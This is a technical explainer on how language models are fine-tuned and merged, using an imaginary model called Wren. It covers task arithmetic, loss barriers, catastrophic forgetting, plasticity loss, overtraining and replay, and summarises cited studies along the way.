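# Repeated Fine-Tuning and Model Merging: What a Model Keeps, What It Loses, and When It Is Still the Same Model

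## How models are fine-tuned, merged and reused

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. A medium-sized model has several billion of them. Developers usually modify a model after first training it. They fine-tune it by training it further on new data or toward a new objective, and they merge it with other models by combining their weights into one set, usually through some form of averaging. When a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune or merge it, and the original developer may never know. Researchers have studied these practices mainly to learn how much of a model's ability survives them, but the practices also raise the question of when a changed model is still the same model.

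### The life of one model

Wren is an imaginary open-weight model with seven billion weights. Its developer sets the weights to random numbers, then trains Wren to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, takes most of the computing budget. At the end the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. This checkpoint, Wren-Base, continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. So the developer fine-tunes it on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), then uses some reinforcement learning, and publishes the result as Wren-Instruct.

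Most real models go through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe this as the conventional sequence in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, which examines checkpoints that developers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception, since its developer applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

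A legal software firm downloads Wren-Instruct and fine-tunes it on contracts, and a university group fine-tunes the same checkpoint on Spanish. The resulting models, Wren-Contracts and Wren-Spanish, are siblings because they share a base model, Wren-Instruct. A base model is whichever checkpoint a given fine-tuning or merge starts from, so the model produced by one step can be the base for the next. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, treat separate teams working from one base as the usual reason for merging. A hobbyist merges the two siblings and uploads the result as Wren-Duo, which a start-up then builds into a tool that helps Spanish-speaking tenants read their leases.

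By this point nobody who made Wren has tested the model that the tenants are using. A model's lineage is the record of which models its weights descend from, and the start-up may know only the last entry. If nobody kept the record, an investigator can look for a fingerprint, a measurable trait of the weights or outputs that shows which model this one descends from. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* that a merged model has the same architecture and size as its parents. Someone else can therefore put Wren-Duo into another merge, and hobbyists and researchers already merge models this way over many rounds.

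### What each kind of training changes

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers that someone supplies. The training program takes a prompt x and an example answer y, looks up the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights so that those tokens become more probable. The quantity it pushes down is

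loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where π is the model's probability for token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. The example may be quite unlike anything the model would have written. SFT pulls the model toward it all the same.

On-policy training uses answers the model has just produced. For example, Wren writes eight solutions to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less so. The updated model then writes the next batch. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO work this way. Because the model could already produce these answers, learning from them generally requires a smaller change in its behaviour.

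The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's:

KL(new ‖ old) = average, over answers drawn from the new model, of log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)].

Suppose the old model answers "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the new one answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For two identical models it would be zero. Swapping the roles of old and new gives 0.51, so a figure needs its direction stated. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures drift as the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, computed on the new task.

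SFT also changes far more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does. Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after each stage and found that SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. They count DPO and KTO as reinforcement learning, although these methods usually learn from a stored collection of judged answers. Those two methods had the highest figures, so sampling new answers during training cannot be the whole cause. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning using training answers close to what the model would have produced anyway, which can also be true of stored answers if the model has first had SFT on them.

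Rounding explains much of this apparent stillness. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that the smallest change this format can register is roughly 1/256 of the weight's own size, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before the stored number changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that most of the seemingly untouched weights had changed once rounding was accounted for. It also found that reinforcement learning updates fall in much the same places from run to run, which rounding does not explain. It is safer to say that reinforcement learning moves most weights very little, while SFT moves most of them enough to change the stored numbers.

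A third technique, the LoRA adapter, limits the change by training a small set of added weights while the base model's own weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (2021) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension, r, is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many. B usually starts at zero, so that the adapter has no effect until training begins, and afterwards the developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. This addition will generally change every number in the matrix, but a rank-16 update can act in at most 16 independent directions. By contrast, the reinforcement-learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed fewer weights but spanned nearly all the available directions.

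### Merging, worked on three weights

Whatever the training method, one subtraction captures what it did. The task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base,

where θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), who proposed it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that one can add and subtract these vectors like ordinary quantities.

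Two merging rules cover much of what people do. Plain averaging takes the mean of N models, θ_merged = (θ₁ + … + θ_N)/N. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base, θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N), with a scaling number λ that the person merging picks by testing on held-out data. If Wren had only three weights, the hobbyist's merge could look like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
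|---|---|---|---|
| Wren-Instruct (base) | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Wren-Contracts | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Wren-Spanish | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Task vector, Contracts | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector, Spanish | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

Only the contracts training changed weight 1, and only the Spanish training changed weight 2. Averaging halves both changes because the other sibling still has the base value for that weight, while task arithmetic at λ = 1 keeps both in full. Task arithmetic at λ = 0.5 gives the same result as averaging, as it does for any number of siblings N at λ = 1/N. Contracts training lowered weight 3 and Spanish training raised it by a larger amount, so both methods put the merged value above the base, opposite to the change contracts training made.

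Three other methods, which turn up throughout the literature, handle such details differently:

- SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either; SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the original length.
- TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, decides for each weight whether the remaining changes point mainly up or mainly down, and averages only those that agree. On weight 3 it would drop the −0.2 and keep the +0.4, for a merged value of −0.6.
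- DARE deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and enlarges the survivors to compensate. With half deleted, the survivors double. People often apply TIES to what remains.

Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on CLIP, an image-recognition model that they had fine-tuned separately for eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs. Adding two task vectors produced a model with 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy, and adding all eight produced one with 91.2%. To test subtraction, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and general text prediction was almost unaffected. Their vectors for different tasks were close to perpendicular, so real specialists may interfere with each other less than the toy ones do at weight 3. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports near-perpendicular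 updates for two models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why averaging can work at all

*Model soups* (2022) found that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of a model often gave a better model than picking the best one. It is surprising that this works at all. A neural network passes its input through dozens of layers, each of which applies a nonlinear transformation to the output of the last, so there is no obvious reason why averaging two networks' weights should produce a network that computes anything sensible.

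The standard explanation is geometric. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the height of the ground showing the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Training walks downhill into some low-lying region, or basin. The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the line stays on low ground the average works, and if it crosses a ridge the average fails. The height of the ridge is the loss barrier:

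barrier = highest loss on the line − mean of the losses at its two ends.

Some papers subtract the higher of the two models' losses instead, which gives a somewhat smaller number. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) calls two models linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, gave early evidence that models fine-tuned from a shared base stay in the same basin. They fine-tuned pairs of image models from the same pretrained weights, on images such as chest X-rays and clip art, and trained other pairs from random weights. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned models but clear barriers between the others, even when both models in a pair had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together. On clip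 art they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for the pairs with a random start. Distance matters because, according to Song and Zheng (2026) in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the maximum increase in loss from averaging two fully trained models grows with the square of the distance between them. On the clip-art figures, that maximum would be about 21 times higher for the random-start pair if the loss surface were equally curved everywhere, which is not a safe assumption.

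Separately trained models are also harder to merge because their internal units may be in different orders. Shuffling a network's units along with their connections doesn't change what it computes. Unit 1 might respond to digits and unit 2 to question marks in one network, while the roles are reversed in another. Averaging the two networks' weights would produce units that each respond weakly to both. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model inherit the same order.

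*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) measures this effect in language models by interpolating between separately pretrained Pythia models of the same size, from 14 million to one billion weights. The barriers ranged from 4.60 to 9.89. Even the lowest increases the model's average uncertainty about the next token roughly a hundredfold. Aligning the two models' internal coordinates reduced the barriers to between 0.18 and 0.86. The barrier for OLMo-7B, a model from another family, remained significantly higher after alignment. So separate pretraining does not rule out merging two models of identical design, but merging them takes considerable work and may still fail.

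*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) measured barriers below 0.35 between LoRA specialists that shared a Qwen 3.5 base. The barrier rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the amount that was best for each specialist alone. The gap between these results and Li and Shen's is large, although the comparison is rough because the models and test data differ.

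Models fine-tuned from the same base do not always merge well. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can settle in a small set of separate basins, or regions of low loss. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that a large learning rate, which makes each training step bigger, can create a ridge of higher loss between a model and its own fine-tuned version. Even a low-loss path between two models may not be enough for a good merge. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) argue that adding task vectors works when each one changes the model's behaviour only on its own task, a property they call weight disentanglement. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that a long shared history makes straight-line averaging more plausible but does not make every merge safe.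 Researchers use the term merge collapse for a severe drop in a merged model's performance on tasks that its parents handled well.

### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning can damage a model even if it is never merged. In the classic demonstration, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen single-digit addition problems that involve a one, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the seventeen that involve a two. After a single pass through the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. At first it also did worse on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried remedies including more internal units, slower learning and extra practice on the old problems, but none reduced the interference to near human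 levels. The interference occurs because the network stores many facts in the same weights, and training on new problems changes those weights without preserving the old answers.

Researchers now usually call this catastrophic forgetting. In general, forgetting means losing some or all of an ability after further training. If Wren-Contracts writes worse computer code than Wren-Instruct did, it has forgotten. One common remedy is replay, which mixes old data, or text the model generates itself, into the new training data to preserve old abilities.

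Plasticity loss, unlike forgetting, is a decline in the model's ability to learn new things. A much-trained descendant of Wren might still do everything that Wren-Instruct could, yet need far more examples than Wren-Instruct to learn Portuguese, or never become as good at it. Developers can test for forgetting by repeating an earlier evaluation, but to test for plasticity loss they need to train the model and a less-trained one on the same new material and compare their progress. A model can fail one test and pass the other, so a developer who measures only old abilities will not notice that the model has become harder to train.

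### Three questions about sameness

Suppose that a tenant asks the start-up whether its tool "is" Wren. She could mean any of three things.

Wren-Duo descends from Wren by two routes, through Contracts and through Spanish. This is a fact about its lineage, so it would still be true if later fine-tuning had wiped out everything recognisable in the model's behaviour.

To judge whether a model behaves like Wren, we compare their outputs. The similarity is a matter of degree and depends on the prompts. For example, Wren-Duo may respond like Wren-Instruct to small talk but differently to questions about contract law. A model with none of Wren's weights could behave more like Wren than Wren-Duo does, if someone had trained it to imitate Wren's answers.

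Whether to treat Wren-Duo as Wren is a decision about testing and responsibility. Suppose the developer ran safety tests on Wren-Instruct and published the results. Someone has to decide whether those results still count for Wren-Duo or the tests must be run again. They also have to decide who is responsible if the tool misreads a lease: the developer, the law firm's supplier, the university group, the hobbyist or the start-up. Wren-Duo's descent and behaviour are both relevant, but people who agree on every fact about its weights and outputs can still disagree about these decisions.

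## The case that each round of training costs a model something

By 2023, researchers were studying forgetting in large language models as well as in small networks like McCloskey and Cohen's. That year Luo and colleagues published an empirical study of repeated fine-tuning in large language models. Researchers have since studied why the losses occur and whether any of them are unavoidable. The strongest pessimistic case combines three claims. A model can run out of room and have to overwrite something to learn anything new. Long training can make it slower to learn, and long pretraining can make its existing abilities easier to damage.

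If this holds for a model of Wren's size, the law firm, the university group and the start-up each make Wren slightly worse at something, however careful they are. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller models, so it may not apply to Wren.

### When a model runs out of room

A model has a fixed number of weights, and each weight can hold a limited amount of information. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies to put this limit at typically 2 to 4 bits per weight for modern language models. They argue that a model close to the limit can absorb new information only by overwriting what it learned before.

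In their main test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, varying the share of Spanish from run to run. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, the model can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. It never reached a low loss on both languages at once because it was too small for both. Forgetting in the usual sense can't explain this, since the model saw both languages throughout training.

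They then compared two models of this size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight (120 million tokens) and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion). Twenty tokens per weight is a common estimate of how much text makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They fine-tuned both models on Spanish using a form of replay, which penalized each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one lost some English for every gain in Spanish, and adjusting the penalty only changed the balance between the two.

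In a larger set of runs, Marek and colleagues fixed a target loss on Spanish and varied the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong one, small or heavily trained models had not reached the target after 100 passes through the data. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. This was also true when they fine-tuned models trained on general web text to do mathematics, although replay made more difference than size in that case.

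These experiments are stronger evidence for the trade-off than for its cause. Even the lightly trained model had seen 120 million tokens, which at roughly four characters per token is about 480 megabytes of text, at least 160 times what it can store. It presumably had room to spare because it had not yet learned most of what that text could teach it. The number of tokens per weight is therefore only a rough guide to how full a model is. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used stand-ins for capacity, such as model size and pretraining loss, and did not measure the stored information directly. Their best evidence that storage is the problem comes from the runs on mixed English and Spanish.

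### Slower learning after long training

A model with spare capacity may still become worse at learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the company Zyphra, 2026) reports tests for this effect in eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights. Those counts exclude the weights that convert tokens into numbers, which would have made up most of the total in the smaller models.

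They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each language. After Russian, the sequence began again with new samples of text. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs went through 48 cycles, or nearly 2 trillion tokens.

At the end of each cycle they made a copy of the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and threw it away. Vietnamese therefore remained new to the model however long the experiment went on. They chose it because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, so a model could get little help from what it already knew. During each test they tracked the loss on Vietnamese text that they had held back, and calculated the area under that curve (AUC). A smaller area means faster learning. They reported the result after cycle k as a percentage change from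 the result after the first cycle:

change = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC₁ − 1).

At first the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. The area fell by 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the one with 314 million, probably because some of what they learned from other languages carried over. Eventually every model began to get worse. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights did so after the seventh.

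Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra tests within cycles and smoothed the results to locate the turning points more exactly. The first two columns below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Weights | Turning point, in language blocks | Tokens seen by then | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
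| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

They summarised the pattern with a scaling law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of language blocks before the turning point and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model multiplies T by about 1.77. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models put off plasticity loss but do not escape it, and that each increase in size buys proportionally less delay.

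The table clearly shows the delay, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.10 and rests on eight models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean that the delay grows in proportion to size. A straight line also fitted the eight points almost as well as the scaling law, although it predicted the result for a model left out of the fit less accurately.

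The turning point marks when a model stops getting better at learning Vietnamese, which can be long before it is worse than when it started. The model with 27 million weights reached its turning point after about 80 billion tokens, but its performance didn't fall below its level after the first cycle until 320 billion.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models eventually became slower learners too, so the effect doesn't require changing languages. The 27-million-weight model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The comparison is rough because one starting level was measured after 5 billion tokens and the other after 40 billion. Still, it suggests that the total amount of training matters at least as much as the number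 of task changes.

Nobody has yet found the cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked the average size of the weights, the share of units that were nearly inactive, and the share of attention heads that had stopped working normally. (Attention heads select which earlier tokens the network uses.) In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But none of the three measures matched the decline across all model sizes. The model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, yet its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

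Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a related effect by a different method. In more than 450 runs, they pretrained models on general web text and then gave them a second stage of training. In one group of experiments, the second stage used computer code or mathematics, starting from a base of 100 million weights. The final loss L on the new material followed a formula:

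L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and the remaining symbols are positive constants. D₁ appears twice because it has two opposite effects. More pretraining lowers the loss on code at the start of the second stage, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each additional token of code helps less.

The formula implies that, with enough second-stage training, a base model with more pretraining ends up worse at code than one with less. This happens once log D₂ exceeds α₁/α₃, when the combined exponent of D₁, −α₁ + α₃ log D₂, becomes positive. Liew and Kato use the formula to advise when a developer should train from scratch, although they note that it has limits at extremely large numbers of tokens. The formula was still the best fit when a quarter of the second-stage data came from the first stage, so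 this amount of replay did not remove the effect.

Both studies used second stages much larger than most fine-tuning. Liew and Kato left out instruction tuning, which typically uses a few million tokens or fewer, because its scaling is harder to analyse. Their results apply more directly to a developer who trains Wren-Base on billions of tokens of Spanish than to the firm that fine-tunes Wren-Instruct on its contracts.

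### Fragility after long pretraining

The best evidence from a model that people use comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took several published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion weights, and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) that worked best.

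Later checkpoints were always better before fine-tuning, but not always afterward. Once fine-tuned, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges how well an assistant follows instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The drop is small for such a strong name, but it matters because developers pay for more pretraining to get a better model.

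The pattern depended on the task. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, it scored higher on that skill the more pretraining it had already had. The damage appeared on other tests, such as PIQA, which measures physical common sense.

Springer and colleagues attribute these results to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more harm the longer the model has been pretrained. To test this, they pretrained small models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining. As pretraining grew longer, the noisy models improved at first, then got worse once the growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining. With more noise, this decline began after less pretraining.

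Springer and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a feature of size σ reduces the network's error by σ². But noise can disturb each new feature, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of size 3 reduces the error by 9 and adds at least 1.5 through noise, so the feature is worth learning. A feature of size 0.2 reduces the error by only 0.04 and adds at least 0.1. Once pretraining reaches features that small, each new one makes the noisy network worse.

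They proved a similar result for fine-tuning, provided that the new task differs enough from the old one. Holding the weights close to their original values delays the damage, but the network then learns the new task less well. The proof is for linear networks, which are far simpler than language models, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how large the effect is in real models.

In experiments on small language models, fine-tuning produced less uniform results than random noise did. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage after longer pretraining, as predicted. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each model and task, as a developer normally would. Longer pretraining still eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting general web text for four of the six tasks in their main comparison, but worse at the new task for only two.

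They also found no catastrophic overtraining in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only weak evidence against their account, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per weight, and the trouble in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. A seven-billion-weight model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. Still, the effect hasn't been demonstrated at Wren's size, and nobody knows whether tokens per weight is the right quantity to match.

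The decline in OLMo-1B also has a rival explanation. All the published checkpoints came from a single run in which the developer gradually lowered the learning rate, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they had seen. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate, which they say moves the model into a region where the loss surface curves more sharply and fine-tuning does more damage.

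Springer and colleagues had partly controlled for the learning rate. They lowered it to zero in all their small models, and the models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the learning rate could still be responsible. On the other hand, they found that large changes to the weights did more harm than sharpness alone would predict. If the learning rate is responsible, a developer can change the schedule and keep the extra pretraining, but if the amount of text is responsible, some fragility comes with the improvement.

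Rofin and colleagues also provide some of the most direct support for the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model lose something. They fine-tuned four models with about one billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), and all four lost some general ability, measured on six tasks unrelated to following instructions. But how much the models lost varied greatly with the learning rate, and the researchers deliberately trained them until they overfitted, which a careful developer would avoid.

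Long pretraining may also affect merging. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbs fine-tuning runs and measures the resulting loss barriers. In small image models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. In language models it did not consistently help, and in some larger ones it made fine-tuning less stable. If extra pretraining also made Wren's fine-tuning less stable, the contracts and Spanish versions could be harder to average, even though they share a base.

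### How far the case extends to large models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate when larger models would reach the turning point. The estimates are about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. They note that both figures are consistent with the OLMo results, in which the smaller model declined after more than 2 trillion tokens and the larger one showed no decline by 3 trillion.

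This agreement is weaker than it looks. The larger OLMo model had seen only a third of the number of tokens at which the law first predicts a change, so its result would fit almost any theory in which the effect comes late. The tests in Vietnamese also measured only how fast a model learned something new, while much of the decline in OLMo-1B was in abilities it had before fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues describe models with long pretraining as more plastic, or more prone to learn new features and lose old ones, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the OLMo results as a loss of plasticity. A model could perhaps change too readily over a short fine-tuning and still learn more slowly over billions of tokens, but neither study tested for both.

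The prediction for seven billion weights is also very uncertain, because it extends the law to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. Applying the standard regression formula to the eight turning points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 trillion to 34 trillion tokens for the fitted line. Even this interval assumes the law keeps the same form at larger sizes.

Modern pretraining budgets fall within that range. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the scaling law puts the turning point for a model of that size at about 10 trillion. If the law holds, some widely used base models had already passed their turning point when they were released.

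The same figures suggest that an ordinary round of fine-tuning adds very little. If the law firm uses 10 million tokens of contracts, that is about one millionth of the 9 trillion tokens that the law predicts for a model of Wren's size, and a hundred such rounds would add about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that plasticity depends on the total number of tokens, which nobody has tested for many short rounds. Every language block in the Zyphra experiment was 5 billion tokens long, and changing the data more often might do harm that the total doesn't capture.

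The capacity argument is harder to extend by formula, because Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million weights. The largest they used had about a billion, and replay eliminated almost all the forgetting in that model. But the storage arithmetic still applies to Wren, whose seven billion weights can hold 14 to 28 billion bits at 2 to 4 bits each, or about 1.75 to 3.5 gigabytes. Wren would have to train on 119 trillion tokens to reach 17,000 tokens per weight, as the overfull small model did. Marek and colleagues mention models trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, but these are small models that developers train for a very long time so that they are cheap to run. A shortage of room should appear first in small models of this kind.

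Even if Wren were completely full, the contracts would need little space. If each token of a contract contains about three bits of information that Wren cannot already predict, memorising all 10 million tokens word for word would take 30 million bits, or between 0.1% and 0.2% of Wren's capacity. Learning Spanish was a far larger demand on a model that could hold only 3 megabytes.

A model with no spare capacity would have to lose at least this much, and ordinary fine-tuning can destroy much more. The SFT loss measures only how well the model reproduces the example answers. It does not limit changes to weights that Wren doesn't need for contracts, or steer training away from the weights Wren uses to write code. If Wren-Contracts became much worse at programming, a lack of capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

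## The case that careful training prevents most of the loss

The way the firm trained Wren-Contracts is a more likely cause of serious damage to it. Two copies of a model can reach the same score on a new task while one loses almost none of its general ability and the other loses much of it, so learning the task can't have required the loss.

Researchers who hold this view disagree about what prevents the loss. Some credit replay, some credit on-policy training, and others argue that ordinary SFT with gentler settings does nearly as well. The disagreement matters to the law firm because the remedies differ in cost and in what the firm would have to measure.

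### Replay

Replay adds a second term to the SFT loss, so that losing old behaviour also carries a cost:

L = L_new + λ · L_replay.

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new examples, L_replay is a loss on old or self-generated text, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. Marek and colleagues tried two forms of L_replay. One is the usual next-token loss, which simply trains the model on the replay text. The other is the penalty from their English and Spanish experiments, which compares the new model with a frozen copy made before fine-tuning:

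L_replay = KL(old ‖ new) = average, over text drawn from the old model, of [log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)].

The old model is frozen, so the first term never changes. Training can lower the penalty only by keeping the old model's text probable, which is also what the next-token loss does with that text. On self-generated text, the two losses push the weights in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy. Suppose the old Wren would continue "The tenant must pay the" with "rent" at 0.6, "deposit" at 0.3 and "landlord" at 0.1. The next-token loss uses only the sampled word, perhaps "deposit", and pushes its probability up. The KL penalty compares all three probabilities and has no gradient if they still match.

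Marek and colleagues first tested replay on a model with 2 million weights, which learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With standard training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one, but with replay it forgot nothing. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the current model and used it to generate practice problems for the earlier tasks, instead of storing old examples.

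The next experiment used a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, and it worked as well on self-generated text as on the real pretraining data. This is useful to anyone who downloads a model, since developers seldom publish the pretraining data. A LoRA adapter learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, so limiting the size of an update does not by itself prevent forgetting.

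Their largest test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant model with about one billion weights, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describining computer chips. An assistant model normally needs a question, and it is hard to write questions that cover everything a model has learned, so Marek and colleagues gave it only the special marker that opens a document. It produced text much like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

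Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so the experiment used another model's, OLMo 3's, for comparison. On three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Training on the OLMo data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because Llama had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text. A developer who has to replay another model's data should therefore use the KL penalty.

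Replay also lets a developer train faster. In models with 6 million weights, Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps, so halving the rate doubled the training time. With replay, forgetting stayed low even at a high learning rate. Replay has a limit in models with no spare capacity, as their overfull English and Spanish model showed.

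### Why a model's own answers may move it less

On-policy training may protect old abilities without any replay text. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, Wren gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Wren trains on a batch of its own answers, of which about 40% are A and 10% are B. The checking program rewards both, so both become more probable and the wrong answers become less so. If A and B keep their original ratio and the wrong answers disappear, Wren ends up giving A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is ln 2, or about 0.69.

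Now suppose a lawyer writes the example answers and always chooses B. SFT pulls Wren toward giving B every time. That solution is just as correct, but its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30, and the SFT loss does not favour the solution with the smaller divergence.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that removing a model's wrong answers and keeping its correct ones in their original proportions gives a distribution closer to the original model, in this direction of KL, than any other that is always correct. They extended the result to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, under assumptions that a large neural network may not satisfy.

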